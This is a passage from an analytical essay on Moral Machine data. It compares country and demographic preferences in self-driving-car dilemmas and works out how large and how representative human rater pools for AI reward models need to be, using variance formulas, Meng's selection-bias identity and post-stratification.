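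For age, their checks contain enough information to recover approximate AMCEs. Guernsey and Réunion have the highest AMCEs for youth in the open data, at 0.642 and 0.598, and the portal's scores match the data only if both are left out, which brings the maximum down to 0.585. Putting them back changes the four countries' scores by up to 0.12. The change is largest for the highest score, Mexico's 0.68, so the lowest AMCE m must satisfy

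0.68 × [1 − (0.585 − m) / (0.642 − m)] = 0.12,

which gives m ≈ 0.32. The last two rows of the table use this value.

| | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, portal score | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Higher status, portal score | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Young, portal score | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Young, approximate AMCE | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
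| Young, approximate share of choices | 74% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

American visitors spared the younger side about 74% of the time and Chinese visitors about 67%, but the portal's age scores of 0.63 for the United States and 0.10 for China make the two countries look like near-opposites. The portal stretches the gap between the most extreme countries to fill the whole scale, separately for each attribute, so a difference of 0.1 on age is not the same size as a difference of 0.1 on status. Including or excluding two small territories can also move a large country's score by more than a tenth.

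The American AMCE for youth is also almost the same as the worldwide one, partly because the worldwide average weights each country by its number of visitors, and the United States supplied more than most. Awad and colleagues considered weighting countries equally or by population, and thought each method was justifiable but open to criticism.

### Countries and demographic groups on one scale

Doubling the demographic effects converts them to differences in AMCE, so they can be compared with the differences between countries. The country ranges below are approximate. Most come from the chart scales in Awad and colleagues' supplement, and the rest use figures from Ng and Kasneci. The demographic column gives the absolute value of each effect.

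| Preference | AMCEs, from lowest to highest country | Largest demographic effect reported, as a difference in AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.18 (gender, or one standard deviation of religiosity) |
| Law-abiding over jaywalking | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.16 (religiosity) |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 0.12 (gender) |
| Fit over less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.12 (religiosity) |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 0.12 (religiosity) |
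| Young over old | 0.32 to 0.64 | None listed among the largest |
| Larger group over smaller | 0.37 to 0.6 | None listed among the largest |

If the researchers coded the outcome as they describe, a single demographic characteristic makes a surprisingly large difference on the first five attributes, between two fifths and four fifths of the gap between the two most extreme countries. That gap is probably overstated, because small samples tend to produce extreme values. A more typical pair of countries would be closer together.

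I don't think the data supports treating differences between countries as serious while dismissing those between demographic groups, at least for those five attributes. Religious and secular visitors differ about jaywalkers by an amount that would look like a large cultural difference between two countries. The case for worrying more about countries is stronger for age and number, which Awad and colleagues considered the most important attributes for policy. None of the largest demographic effects they list involves either one, while countries differ by about 0.3 on age and more than 0.2 on number.

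Individuals still differ far more than countries do, so nationality, like gender, is a poor predictor of what a particular person will choose. In a dilemma where Americans split 74 to 26 in favour of the young and Chinese respondents split 67 to 33, two random Americans would disagree 38% of the time, two Chinese respondents 44%, and an American and a Chinese respondent 42%.

### Trolley problems in 42 and 45 countries

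All of this comes from one kind of emergency. Trolley problems test a related question, how acceptable people find it to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, in ten languages, to three versions. In the standard version, a switch diverts the trolley onto a side track where one man stands. In the second, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley stops only because it hits the man. In the third, one person pushes another off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

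Respondents in every country put the three trolley-problem sacrifices in the same order, with flipping the switch the most acceptable and pushing someone the least. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied substantially between countries. Awad and colleagues think the consistent order is more likely to come from basic features of human thinking than from cultural norms.

They found that people were more likely to reject the sacrifices in countries with low *relational mobility*, where people find it hard to replace friends and associates and are careful not to alienate them. The association was especially strong in Eastern countries. One explanation is that refusing to sacrifice anybody makes a person look like a trustworthy friend, which matters more when friends are hard to replace. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, cautioned in a press release from the Max Planck Institute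 for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

This study ran its dilemmas in a separate mode of the Moral Machine website, so the two are not fully independent. Its respondents were also volunteers who had found the site themselves. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) avoided that overlap in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma in Eastern, Southern and Western countries in a culturally diverse sample*. They collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries to repeat an American experiment on what makes a sacrifice seem worse.

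The experiment varied whether the person acting used physical force on the victim, and whether the victim's death was the means of saving the others or only a side effect. Physical force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters of countries. In the American experiment, force had mattered more when the death was intended as a means. Bago and colleagues confirmed this in the Western cluster, but in the Eastern and Southern clusters, whether the effect appeared depended on which participants they excluded.

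They also found no strong association between individualism and people's judgements. This doesn't contradict the correlations of 0.43 to 0.50 in the Moral Machine data, because the trolley questions are different from the car questions, but it is a reason not to treat individualism as a general guide to a country's moral views. Across the studies, people in very different places tend to lean the same way and rank cases in the same order, but how strongly they lean varies.

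### Hiring in one country and deploying in another

Suppose a developer recruits American raters who exactly match American visitors to the Moral Machine, then uses the resulting model in China or Japan. Recruiting only Americans is plausible, since Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States. The pool would get the direction of strong preferences right, favouring larger groups and younger people, as visitors from every country in the data did. The developer could be less sure about weaker preferences, such as the preference for sparing women, which visitors showed in nearly all countries.

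An American pool would overstate how strongly Chinese visitors prefer to spare the young. A reward model trained on the American split of 74 to 26 would learn a reward gap of about 1.05 in favour of the young, roughly one and a half times the 0.71 it would learn from the Chinese split of 67 to 33. The two countries would still reach the same decision under a simple majority rule, but if the rule required 70% agreement, only the American pool would adopt a policy of sparing the young.

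Two countries that share the same preferences can still make opposite choices when those preferences conflict, because they may hold them with different strengths. The highest AMCE for number is about 0.6, so the American score of 0.68 corresponds to an AMCE of about 0.53, which is above the American AMCE for youth. In Japan, the AMCE is 0.37 for number and about 0.39 for youth. Americans might therefore lean towards saving two elderly people over one child, and Japanese respondents towards saving the child. AMCEs from separate dilemmas can't settle this, because a preference for number averaged over many groups may not carry over to that particular choice. But a developer who checked only that both countries prefer youth and larger groups would miss the possible disagreement.

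Americans disagree with one another about these dilemmas almost as often as they disagree with Chinese respondents, so a reasonably varied American pool will include people who hold most of the views found elsewhere. But the proportions will be wrong, and training on the average response will hide minority views.

Hiring more Americans would not fix any of this, and hiring from several countries doesn't by itself produce a pool that represents any of them. Filipinos were one of the largest groups among the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey, and the Moral Machine data group the Philippines with Mexico and Peru in one of the nine clusters. An average over such a pool reflects where the suppliers found workers, and it could differ noticeably from the views of people in every country that uses the model.

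## How many raters a randomly drawn pool needs

Suppose a developer draws names by lottery from a list of all the adults in the target population, and everyone drawn agrees to take part. The pool then has no selection bias and differs from the population only by sampling error. Real developers recruit very differently, so a calculation based on this scenario assumes most pools are more representative than they are. But it can still show whether 40 or 400 people could be enough in principle.

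### More answers or more people

Each of n raters judges m dilemmas that set a younger side against an older one, and the software draws a new set for each rater. An answer counts as 1 if the rater spares the younger side and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of 1s that the whole population would give. A single answer has variance p(1 − p). If all nm answers were independent, the variance of the pool's share of 1s would be p(1 − p)/(nm).

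They are not independent, because someone who spares the child once will probably do it again. Let r be the correlation between two answers from the same rater. The sum of one rater's answers then contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to r × p(1 − p), so its variance is m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]. Adding up n unrelated raters multiplies this by n, and dividing the total by nm to get a share divides the variance by (nm)². The AMCE is 2p − 1, which makes its variance four times the variance of the share:

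Var(AMCE) = 4p(1 − p)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The standard error is the square root of this. Rearranging the formula shows why more answers from the same people help less than more people:

Var(AMCE) = 4p(1 − p)/n × [r + (1 − r)/m]

Asking each rater more questions shrinks only the term (1 − r)/m. The term r stays the same because it reflects which people happened to be drawn. Recruiting more raters reduces the contribution of both terms.

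The *effective sample size* is the size of the simple random sample, here of people who answer one question each, that would be as accurate as the sample at hand. For n raters who answer m questions each, it equals nm/[1 + (m − 1)r], where r is the correlation between answers from the same rater. If r is 0.3, 40 raters who answer 13 questions each produce 520 answers, but the effective sample size is only about 113. Asking the same raters more questions could not raise it above 40/0.3, or about 133.

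The same structure appears in the theory of reward models. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) derived an upper limit on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. The limit depends on how much the error varies among one person's answers and how much the average error varies between people. More answers per rater reduce only the part that comes from variation within a person, so with a fixed set of raters the limit never reaches zero. For a fixed number of answers, the limit is lowest when each answer comes from a newly drawn rater. This would require recruiting and training a new person for every judgement, and Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be feasible.

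### What 40 raters can establish

The example uses m = 2 because a Moral Machine session contained two dilemmas on age. The value r = 0.3 is an assumption, chosen to represent people who are fairly but not rigidly consistent. The table applies the formula to a strong preference, the worldwide AMCE of 0.49 for youth, and to a weak one, an AMCE of 0.06. Its last column covers small groups and does not depend on m or r.

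| Raters | Standard error of an AMCE of 0.49 | Pools with the wrong sign for an AMCE of 0.06 | Pools with nobody from a group that is 2% of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.111 | 32% | 45% |
| 101 | 0.070 | 23% | 13% |
| 145 | 0.058 | 18% | 5% |
| 490 | 0.032 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 1% | under 0.01% |

For youth, p is 0.745, and 40 raters give a variance of 0.76/80 × 1.3, or about 0.0123. The true value lies more than four standard errors above zero, so a pool of 40 would almost never show a preference for sparing the old. Small pools do best in cases like this, where a developer needs only the direction of a strong preference, and 40 randomly drawn people are plenty.

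Pools of 40 are much less good at measuring the strength of the preference for sparing the young. In 95% of such pools, the estimated AMCE would fall between about 0.27 and 0.71. The correct reward gap in favour of the young is 1.07, but a reward model would learn a gap of 0.56 from choices at the bottom of that range and 1.77 from choices at the top. Getting the AMCE to within 0.05 in 95% of pools takes about 760 raters. Pools of 40 can also give the wrong result under a demanding decision rule, such as a two-thirds threshold. The population clears that threshold by sparing the young in 74.5% of choices, but roughly 8% of pools of 40 would fall short of it.

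When a preference is weak, a small pool may get even its direction wrong. An AMCE of 0.06 means a split of 53 to 47, and the standard error with 40 raters is 0.127, about twice the preference. Nearly a third of pools that size would get the direction wrong (counting half of the exact ties as wrong). For a 95% chance of the right sign, the true value has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero, which takes about 490 raters. The number of raters needed grows with the inverse square of the preference, so a split of 51 to 49 would take about 4,400.

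These results don't depend heavily on the guess about r. Getting the sign of the weak preference right 95% of the time would take 375 raters if each rater's two answers were unrelated, and 750 if they were always identical. A pool of 40 would still often get the sign wrong if each person answered more questions. The Moral Machine's AMCE of 0.06 is for staying on course, which all 13 dilemmas in a session test. At r = 0.3, going from two answers per person to 13 lowers the share of pools with the wrong sign from 32% to 26%, and an infinite number of answers would lower it only to 24%.

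Reporting only statistically significant preferences would not protect a team from error. In a pool of 40, an estimate has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level, so every significant estimate in the right direction would exaggerate a true AMCE of 0.06 at least fourfold. About one in ten of the significant estimates would have the wrong sign. Stefanelli and Lukac (2020), in *Subjects, Trials, and Levels*, simulated conjoint experiments and found that both kinds of error were especially pronounced when the effective sample was below 3,000 and the significant effect was smaller than 0.03. Researchers can check for these errors before they collect data. Schuessler and Freitag (2020), in *Power Analysis for Conjoint Experiments*, derived formulas that do this for forced choices, but noted that few conjoint studies include explicit sample size planning.

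### Differences between groups take many more people

To find out whether two groups differ, a researcher has to estimate both of their AMCEs, and the errors add up. Suppose the AMCEs of two groups differ by 0.06 and both groups are close to evenly split. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With m = 2 and r = 0.3, the number of raters needed in each group is

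n = 2 × (1.3/2) × [(1.96 + 0.84)/0.06]² ≈ 2,800.

The gap Awad and colleagues reported between men and women in sparing female characters is easier to detect because it is larger, at 0.12 on the AMCE scale. Doubling the difference cuts the number of raters needed to a quarter, or about 700 men and 700 women.

A pool of a few dozen raters is too small to meet either figure. With 20 men and 20 women, the difference between their AMCEs has a standard error of about 0.25, twice the size of the gap. A developer who found no significant difference between the men and women in such a pool would learn almost nothing about whether men and women in the population differ.

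### The people a small pool misses

If a group makes up a share q of the population, the chance that a random pool of n people contains none of its members is (1 − q)ⁿ. A pool of 40 raters therefore has a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of missing a group that makes up 2% of the population. Reducing that chance to about 5% takes 145 raters. In a country with ten separate groups of this size, a random pool of 40 would miss four or five of them on average.

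Leaving out a group that makes up 2% of the population changes the measured share who hold a view by at most two percentage points. The omission matters much more for the spread of views, especially when a question mainly concerns that group. Including one member in a pool of 40 gives the group roughly the right weight, at 2.5%, but one person's opinion can't show how much the group's members disagree. To hear from 40 members, a developer would need a random pool of about 2,000. It would be cheaper to recruit extra people from the group and give each of them less weight in the overall average.

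### Countries with a hundred respondents

The smallest national sample in the Moral Machine's country analysis had 101 people. If they had been a random sample, each giving two answers on age, the AMCE for youth would have a standard error of about 0.07. For a country whose true AMCE was 0.49, 95% of such samples would give an estimate between 0.35 and 0.63. The estimates for all 130 countries run from about 0.32 to 0.64, so chance alone could place an average country near either end of the ranking.

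The difference of about 0.14 between American and Chinese visitors comes from far larger samples, so sampling error is not a concern. Between two countries with 101 respondents each, a difference of that size would usually not be statistically significant. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 430 people in each country. A small sample can also reverse the direction of a weak preference. If a country's true AMCE for sparing women over men were 0.1, about one in ten samples of 101 people would show a preference for men, so a few apparent exceptions to a worldwide pattern might be due to chance.

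Small samples are less of a problem for patterns across many countries. Random errors in different countries are unrelated, so they partly cancel out, and they usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. Sampling error may therefore have slightly lowered the correlations of 0.43 to 0.50 between individualism and three of the preferences, though these correlations may have other problems.

### Estimating one person from a few answers

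Two answers on age are weak evidence of a person's general preference. Somebody who spares the older side both times might always do so, or might usually favour the young and have seen two unusual cases. A *hierarchical model* handles this by treating each person as a member of a group and combining their own answers with what the rest of the group tends to choose.

In the simplest version, the estimate is a weighted average of the person's own share and the group's share. The weight on the person's own share is mr/[1 + (m − 1)r], which rises with the number of answers, m. With m = 2 and r = 0.3, the weight is 0.46. If the group spares the young in 74.5% of choices and a rater spares them in neither of two, the estimate for that rater is about 40%. If the rater instead favoured the old in all of eight choices, the estimate would be 17%.

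Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied a fuller version of this idea to the Moral Machine. They reduced the characters and circumstances to abstract features, such as being female, old or a doctor, and gave each respondent a weight for every feature. An outcome's value to a respondent is the sum of the weights of the characters it saves. The respondent chooses to swerve with probability σ(value of swerving − value of staying), where σ is the same logistic function that reward models use.

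In the model, each respondent's weights come from a normal distribution around the group's average. The model also estimates how the weights are correlated. If people who care a lot about infants also tend to care about pregnant women, one answer about an infant tells us something about how the same person would treat a pregnant woman. Each session has 13 answers for about 18 features, so the model couldn't estimate a respondent's weights without these correlations.

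To test it, Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 who had completed a session. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Accuracy rose steadily as the sample grew, even though the number of answers per person stayed the same. A version that fitted each person separately didn't improve, because it used no information from other people. The hierarchical model, which gave each person individual weights, was also more accurate than a version that used the same weights for everyone. Kim and colleagues plotted these accuracies on a chart and gave no percentages in the text.

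This helps predict the answers of raters already in the pool, but it does less to estimate the population's views. The model's estimate of the group average still depends on which 40 people happened to be in the pool, and Kim and colleagues tested predictions only for people whose answers were in the training data. Borrowing can also misrepresent unusual people. If one rater belongs to a small community with very different values, the model will pull that rater's weights towards everyone else's until it has enough of the rater's answers to outweigh this effect. The model also leaves open how to combine the individual weights into one decision. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) addresses this with a vote.

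### Experiments with parts of the Moral Machine data

The most direct test would be to draw thousands of pools of 40 or 400 visitors from the Moral Machine data, calculate the AMCEs for each pool, and compare them with the full results. This would also replace the assumed r of 0.3 with a measured value for each of the nine attributes. No published study seems to have done this.

The closest work samples judgements instead of people. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) trained models on samples of different sizes to predict which group of pedestrians a visitor would save. Their simple models, which gave each type of character a fixed value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, did very well with about as much data as a large laboratory experiment produces. A neural network, which can learn any combination of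 circumstances, needed more than 100,000 judgements to overtake them. Even when trained on most of 12.5 million judgements, it predicted 77.4% of choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for the best simple model.

So a few thousand judgements are enough to learn most of what is predictable about the average visitor. This supports using modest samples of judgements, but it overstates how well small pools of raters do. A few thousand judgements drawn at random from millions come almost entirely from different people, which is the best case in the variance formula. The same number of judgements from 40 people would be far less informative. Accuracy can also miss errors in the estimated strength of a preference. A model that puts the preference for youth at 60% makes the same prediction as one that puts it at 90% when the options differ only in age.

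The larger data set, with its millions of answers, was useful for finding exceptions. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), a fuller version of the work, Agrawal and colleagues used the neural network's predictions to find cases that the simple model got wrong. For example, visitors do not give criminals the same priority over animals that they give other humans. A new experiment on paid online participants confirmed this with only 326 judgements per dilemma. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals from the car between 11% and 28% less often than other humans.

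The number of answers can also overstate the effective sample size. In one dilemma from Agrawal and colleagues' data, 99.4% of 649 recorded answers were to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, compared with between 11% and 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues attributed the result to noise, but sampling error cannot produce a gap that large among 649 independent people. The species dilemmas averaged fewer than two answers each, so 649 answers to one of them is suspicious. Perhaps a few people submitted it repeatedly, or the site recorded something wrongly. Either way, the effective sample size was far below 649.

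### More items or more raters per item

The variance formula applies to an average over many dilemmas, with new ones for each rater. Developers who evaluate language models often want to know what people think of particular answers, so they have to divide their budget between rating more answers and getting more ratings of each. A thousand ratings can cover 1,000 answers with one rater each, or 20 answers with 50 raters each. Developers must separately decide how many people to hire, since the same 50 people could rate all 20 answers or a different 50 could rate each one.

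A group at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology has studied this choice by simulation. In each run, they generate ratings from a human pool and from two models, one that matches the humans and one made deliberately worse, then check whether a significance test can distinguish the models. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures, and that a fixed budget could give more reliable results when spent on fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to ratings in categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". On every data set they tried, about 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten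 raters per item.

The best way to divide a budget between items and raters depends on what the developer measures. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarised the results as a rule of thumb. Adding items helps more than adding raters when the aim is to see whether a model matches the majority's verdict (the standard of direction), but to capture the range of opinion (the standard of spread), the money should go on more raters per item.

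These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption and tracked raters across items. In one of their data sets, DICES, 123 people each rated the safety of all 350 conversations. When the researchers ignored who gave which rating, 1,000 ratings were enough to separate the models by average error, with 40 raters per conversation. When they resampled whole people, the same number of ratings was enough only with 100 raters per conversation. In a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy from 500 to 2,500. This is again the effect of r, since ratings from the same person add less information than ratings from different people.

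Other studies favour spreading the budget over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document produced more stable rankings of the systems under test than two ratings on half as many documents. It had only three ratings per document, so it could not test the larger numbers that the simulations recommend. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used emotion labels, found that spreading ratings across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 of its budget comparisons, and the difference was significant in 14. A second extra vote on the same item improved the forecasts less than half as much as the first.

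I don't think these findings conflict, because the studies measured different things. Estimates of the average strength of a moral preference, like rankings of several systems, pool information across items, so collecting one rating on each of many items is efficient, as it was for the Moral Machine. An estimate of how people divide over one contested answer has to come from ratings of that answer alone. If opinion is evenly split, ten raters will quite often divide eight to two, and it takes about 96 to estimate the split to within ten percentage points.

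A large pool doesn't help with this if few of its members see each item. When five raters judge an answer, there is a 90% chance that none of them belongs to a given group that makes up 2% of the population. With one rater per comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT data, members of that group would see only 2% of comparisons, even if the developer had drawn a million raters at random.

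## What volunteers can and cannot say about a population

The Moral Machine surveyed people who heard about its website and chose to take part, rather than a random sample, so its results have a tiny sampling error but a selection bias of unknown size. Judging a small rater pool against those results requires some idea of how far the volunteers' answers could be from a population's.

### Who visited the site

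*Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018), a form on study design that accompanies the *Nature* article, describes the participants as internet users who chose to visit the site between 23 June 2016 and 20 December 2017. Only about a quarter of the 2.3 million visitors gave any information about themselves. The form lists 586,000 people aged 15 to 75 with demographic information, of whom 27% were women and 2% chose "others". The 492,921 people in the demographic analysis are about a fifth of all visitors.

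Awad and colleagues report in their supplement that 70% of the sample were men and 28% were women. Most had been to college, and most were in their 20s or 30s. If equal numbers of men and women could have taken part, men were two and a half times as likely as women to do so.

Nobody knows the make-up of the other three quarters. Some never had a chance to answer, because the survey appeared four months after the site opened, and others ignored it or left early. Awad and colleagues checked whether the people who filled it in made unusual choices, and found that their AMCEs had the same direction and similar size as those in the full data. This is decent evidence that survey-takers judge like other visitors, but the check did not cover people who never visited.

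Awad and colleagues defend the sample in two ways. They say it covers a broader range of people than most experiments in psychology and behavioural economics do, which is probably true. They also say it may represent a different target population, the tech-savvy people most likely to have an opinion about self-driving cars and to buy one early. They concede that this is hard to check, since nobody knows whether 28% of such people are women. That population also leaves out many of the people at risk, such as pedestrians with no interest in self-driving cars.

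### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how much error self-selection introduces into an average. He starts from a population of N people. Let G be a person's opinion, for instance 1 if they would spare the younger side in some dilemma and 0 if they wouldn't. Let R be 1 if the person answers the survey and 0 if not. The average of R over the population is f, the fraction who answer.

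The sample mean is the population average of R × G divided by f, because R × G is zero for everyone who stays away. Subtracting the true mean of G gives

error = [average of R × G − f × average of G] / f.

The expression in the brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of G is σ, and the standard deviation of R, which is always 0 or 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves

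error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The error depends on three things: how strongly answering correlates with opinion (ρ), what fraction of the population answers (f), and how much opinion varies (σ). The identity is exact and requires no assumption about why people answered, only that they answered honestly.

A random draw keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N. Meng compares this with tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it. Volunteers are not drawn at random, so nothing keeps their ρ that small.

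The identity also gives an effective sample size that takes bias into account, which the earlier formula for repeated answers from one person did not. A simple random sample of n people has a mean squared error of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error, ρ² × (1 − f)/f × σ², and solving for n gives

effective sample size ≈ [f/(1 − f)] / ρ².

### What 448,125 volunteers are worth

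The largest national sample in the Moral Machine had 448,125 people. Suppose they came from a country with 250 million adults, roughly as many as the United States, and the correlation ρ between taking part and giving a particular answer was 0.005. The fraction of adults sampled, f, is then about 0.0018, and the effective sample size is 0.0018/0.000025, or about 72. On a question that divides the country evenly, the volunteers' average would be off by 5.9 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of 448,125 is 0.15 points.

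The value of 0.005 is an assumption borrowed from politics; nobody has measured ρ for the Moral Machine. Meng estimated ρ at −0.005 in a large American election survey in 2016, where Trump supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are about as informative as 400 from a random sample.

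A correlation of 0.005 is larger than it looks, because ρ can't get anywhere near 1 when so few people take part. In the example, even if everyone who answered held the same view, ρ would be only 0.042. A value of 0.005 means that about 20 in every 10,000 people on one side of the question visited the site, compared with about 16 in every 10,000 on the other, so people on the first side were 27% more likely to visit. Gender was much more strongly related to visiting. If the visitors from this country were 70% men, ρ for being male would be about 0.017, and the 448,125 volunteers would give an estimate of the proportion of men in the country only as accurate as one from six randomly chosen people.

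More traffic would not have helped. If people on one side are always 27% more likely to visit, they make up 55.9% of the sample whether it has 40,000 people or 400,000. (With the ratio fixed, ρ rises as f rises, so the extra volunteers don't reduce the error.) A sample of 99% of a population can't be far wrong, however people joined it, and the blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that this is where the intuition that any big enough sample must be close to the truth comes from. That reasoning doesn't apply to the sample in the example, which covers only 0.18% of the population.

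By the same arithmetic, the tilt reduces a small pool's accuracy less. Forty volunteers with the same 27% tilt would also be off by 5.9 points on average, on top of a typical sampling error of about 7.9 points. With both errors, the pool is about as accurate as a random sample of 26 people. Going from 40 volunteers to 448,125 therefore raises the effective sample size from 26 to 72.

The small pool's 95% confidence interval is also more reliable. It is wide enough that it would contain the true value almost nine times in ten, while the huge sample's interval would almost never contain it, because that sample's error is 79 times its standard error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

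This is a worry for the Moral Machine's comparisons between countries. If ρ is 0.005, the error in the AMCE for youth would be about 0.10 in a country that splits like the United States. The gap between American and Chinese visitors is 0.14, so different selection in the two countries could account for much of it.

### A case with a known answer

Researchers cannot estimate ρ from a survey alone, because the data contain no opinions from people who didn't answer. They also need the true population figure from another source, such as election results or, for a few months in 2021, American vaccination records.

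In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The last column of the table gives each survey's error in mid-May 2021.

| Survey | People per round | How it reached them | Overestimate |
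|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | A standing panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Household Pulse's intervals missed it in almost every round, and Delphi–Facebook's were too narrow to be likely to contain it. In April, Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10. A random sample of 10 people would typically miss an even split by about 16 percentage points. Late reports may have made the CDC's counts slightly inaccurate, but even allowing for a 5% imprecision, Delphi–Facebook's estimate was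 at least 14 points too high.

Two details make the case more worrying for the Moral Machine. Both large surveys began with random draws, one from Facebook's active users and the other from a list of households, and the bias came from who was on the list and who replied. The Moral Machine had no list to draw from. The survey question, whether the respondent had been vaccinated, also required little interpretation.

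We can't use this comparison to estimate the size of the Moral Machine's bias, though. Getting vaccinated and answering a survey about it may both depend on trust in institutions, but there is no obvious reason why preferring to spare a child over an adult should be as closely tied to visiting a website. The correlation between participation and people's answers could be smaller or larger for moral questions, and we can't check it without an official count of a country's moral intuitions, which doesn't exist.

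### Weighting the volunteers

The standard correction is *post-stratification*, which weights respondents so that each demographic group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 40, but 80% of a survey's volunteers are. The younger volunteers spare the younger side in 80% of choices and the older volunteers in 60%. The unweighted result is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. The researcher weights each younger volunteer by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which changes the result to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%.

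Weighting reduces precision because the result depends heavily on a few people. A thousand volunteers with these weights are about as informative as 640 with equal weights, and in a pool of 40, eight older people would carry half the total weight. A weighted version of Meng's identity accounts for this loss. In it, (1 − f)/f becomes (1 − f + CV²)/f, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and ρ becomes the correlation between opinion and weighted participation. Here CV² is 0.56, which on its own would make the error 25% larger, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than a fifth.

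Whether weighting brings the estimate closer to the true national figure depends on how closely the views of older volunteers match those of older people who didn't volunteer, which the data can't show. Weighting corrects each group's share of the sample, but it can't correct for unusual volunteers within a group. Suppose older adults in general would spare the young in 50% of choices. The true national figure is then 65%, and weighting has closed a bit more than half of the gap by moving the estimate from 76% to 70%. But if older adults in general would spare the young in 75% of choices, and the few who volunteered were unusual, the true figure is 77.5% and weighting has increased the error from 1.5 points to 7.5.

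Awad and colleagues tried post-stratification on the Americans who had filled in the survey. They sorted these respondents into 300 cells by age (six levels), gender (two), income (five) and education (five), and compared the cells with 15 million records from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2012 to 2016. Men and young people were over-represented among the respondents. Twenty cells had no Moral Machine respondents, and the researchers dropped them, which removed less than 4% of the census data. They then weighted each respondent by their cell's share of the census data divided by its share of the Moral Machine data.

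Only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. The five strongest preferences kept their order and changed only slightly in size. This is reassuring about the imbalance in age, gender, income and education, at least for one country. But Awad and colleagues called it a strong assumption that participants resemble non-participants in the same cell, and noted that the other 129 countries would each need the same analysis.

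The change would also be small when demographic groups differ only slightly in their choices, whether or not the volunteers resemble everyone else. But the cells left out religiosity, which had some of the largest effects. If American adults were one standard deviation more religious than the American visitors, and religiosity had the same relationship to choices among non-visitors, the AMCE for sparing humans over pets would be about 0.18 too low and the one for sparing the law-abiding about 0.16 too high.

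The vaccine surveys show how much error can remain after careful weighting. Delphi–Facebook did not weight on education or race. It under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, which explains some of its error. But the Household Pulse weighted on education, race, age, sex and state, and still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that partisanship may have been part of the problem, since it is correlated with both vaccination and willingness to answer surveys.

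### The argument from cultural patterns

Countries with similar cultures tended to give similar answers. For example, a country's cultural distance from the United States had a correlation of 0.49 with how much its answers differed from American ones. Awad and colleagues also argue that such correlations support the external validity of the platform "despite the self-selected nature of our sample".

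The differences between countries must contain real information about culture, because the countries would not have lined up with an independent survey of values if visitors had clicked at random or if most of them had been joking.

But a correlation cannot reveal an error that all the countries share. Suppose the true AMCEs for youth in three countries are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, and that in each country the people drawn to the site favour the young by 0.15 more than their compatriots do. The survey estimates would then be 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. All three are 0.15 too high, yet their correlation with any measure of culture is the same as that of the true values.

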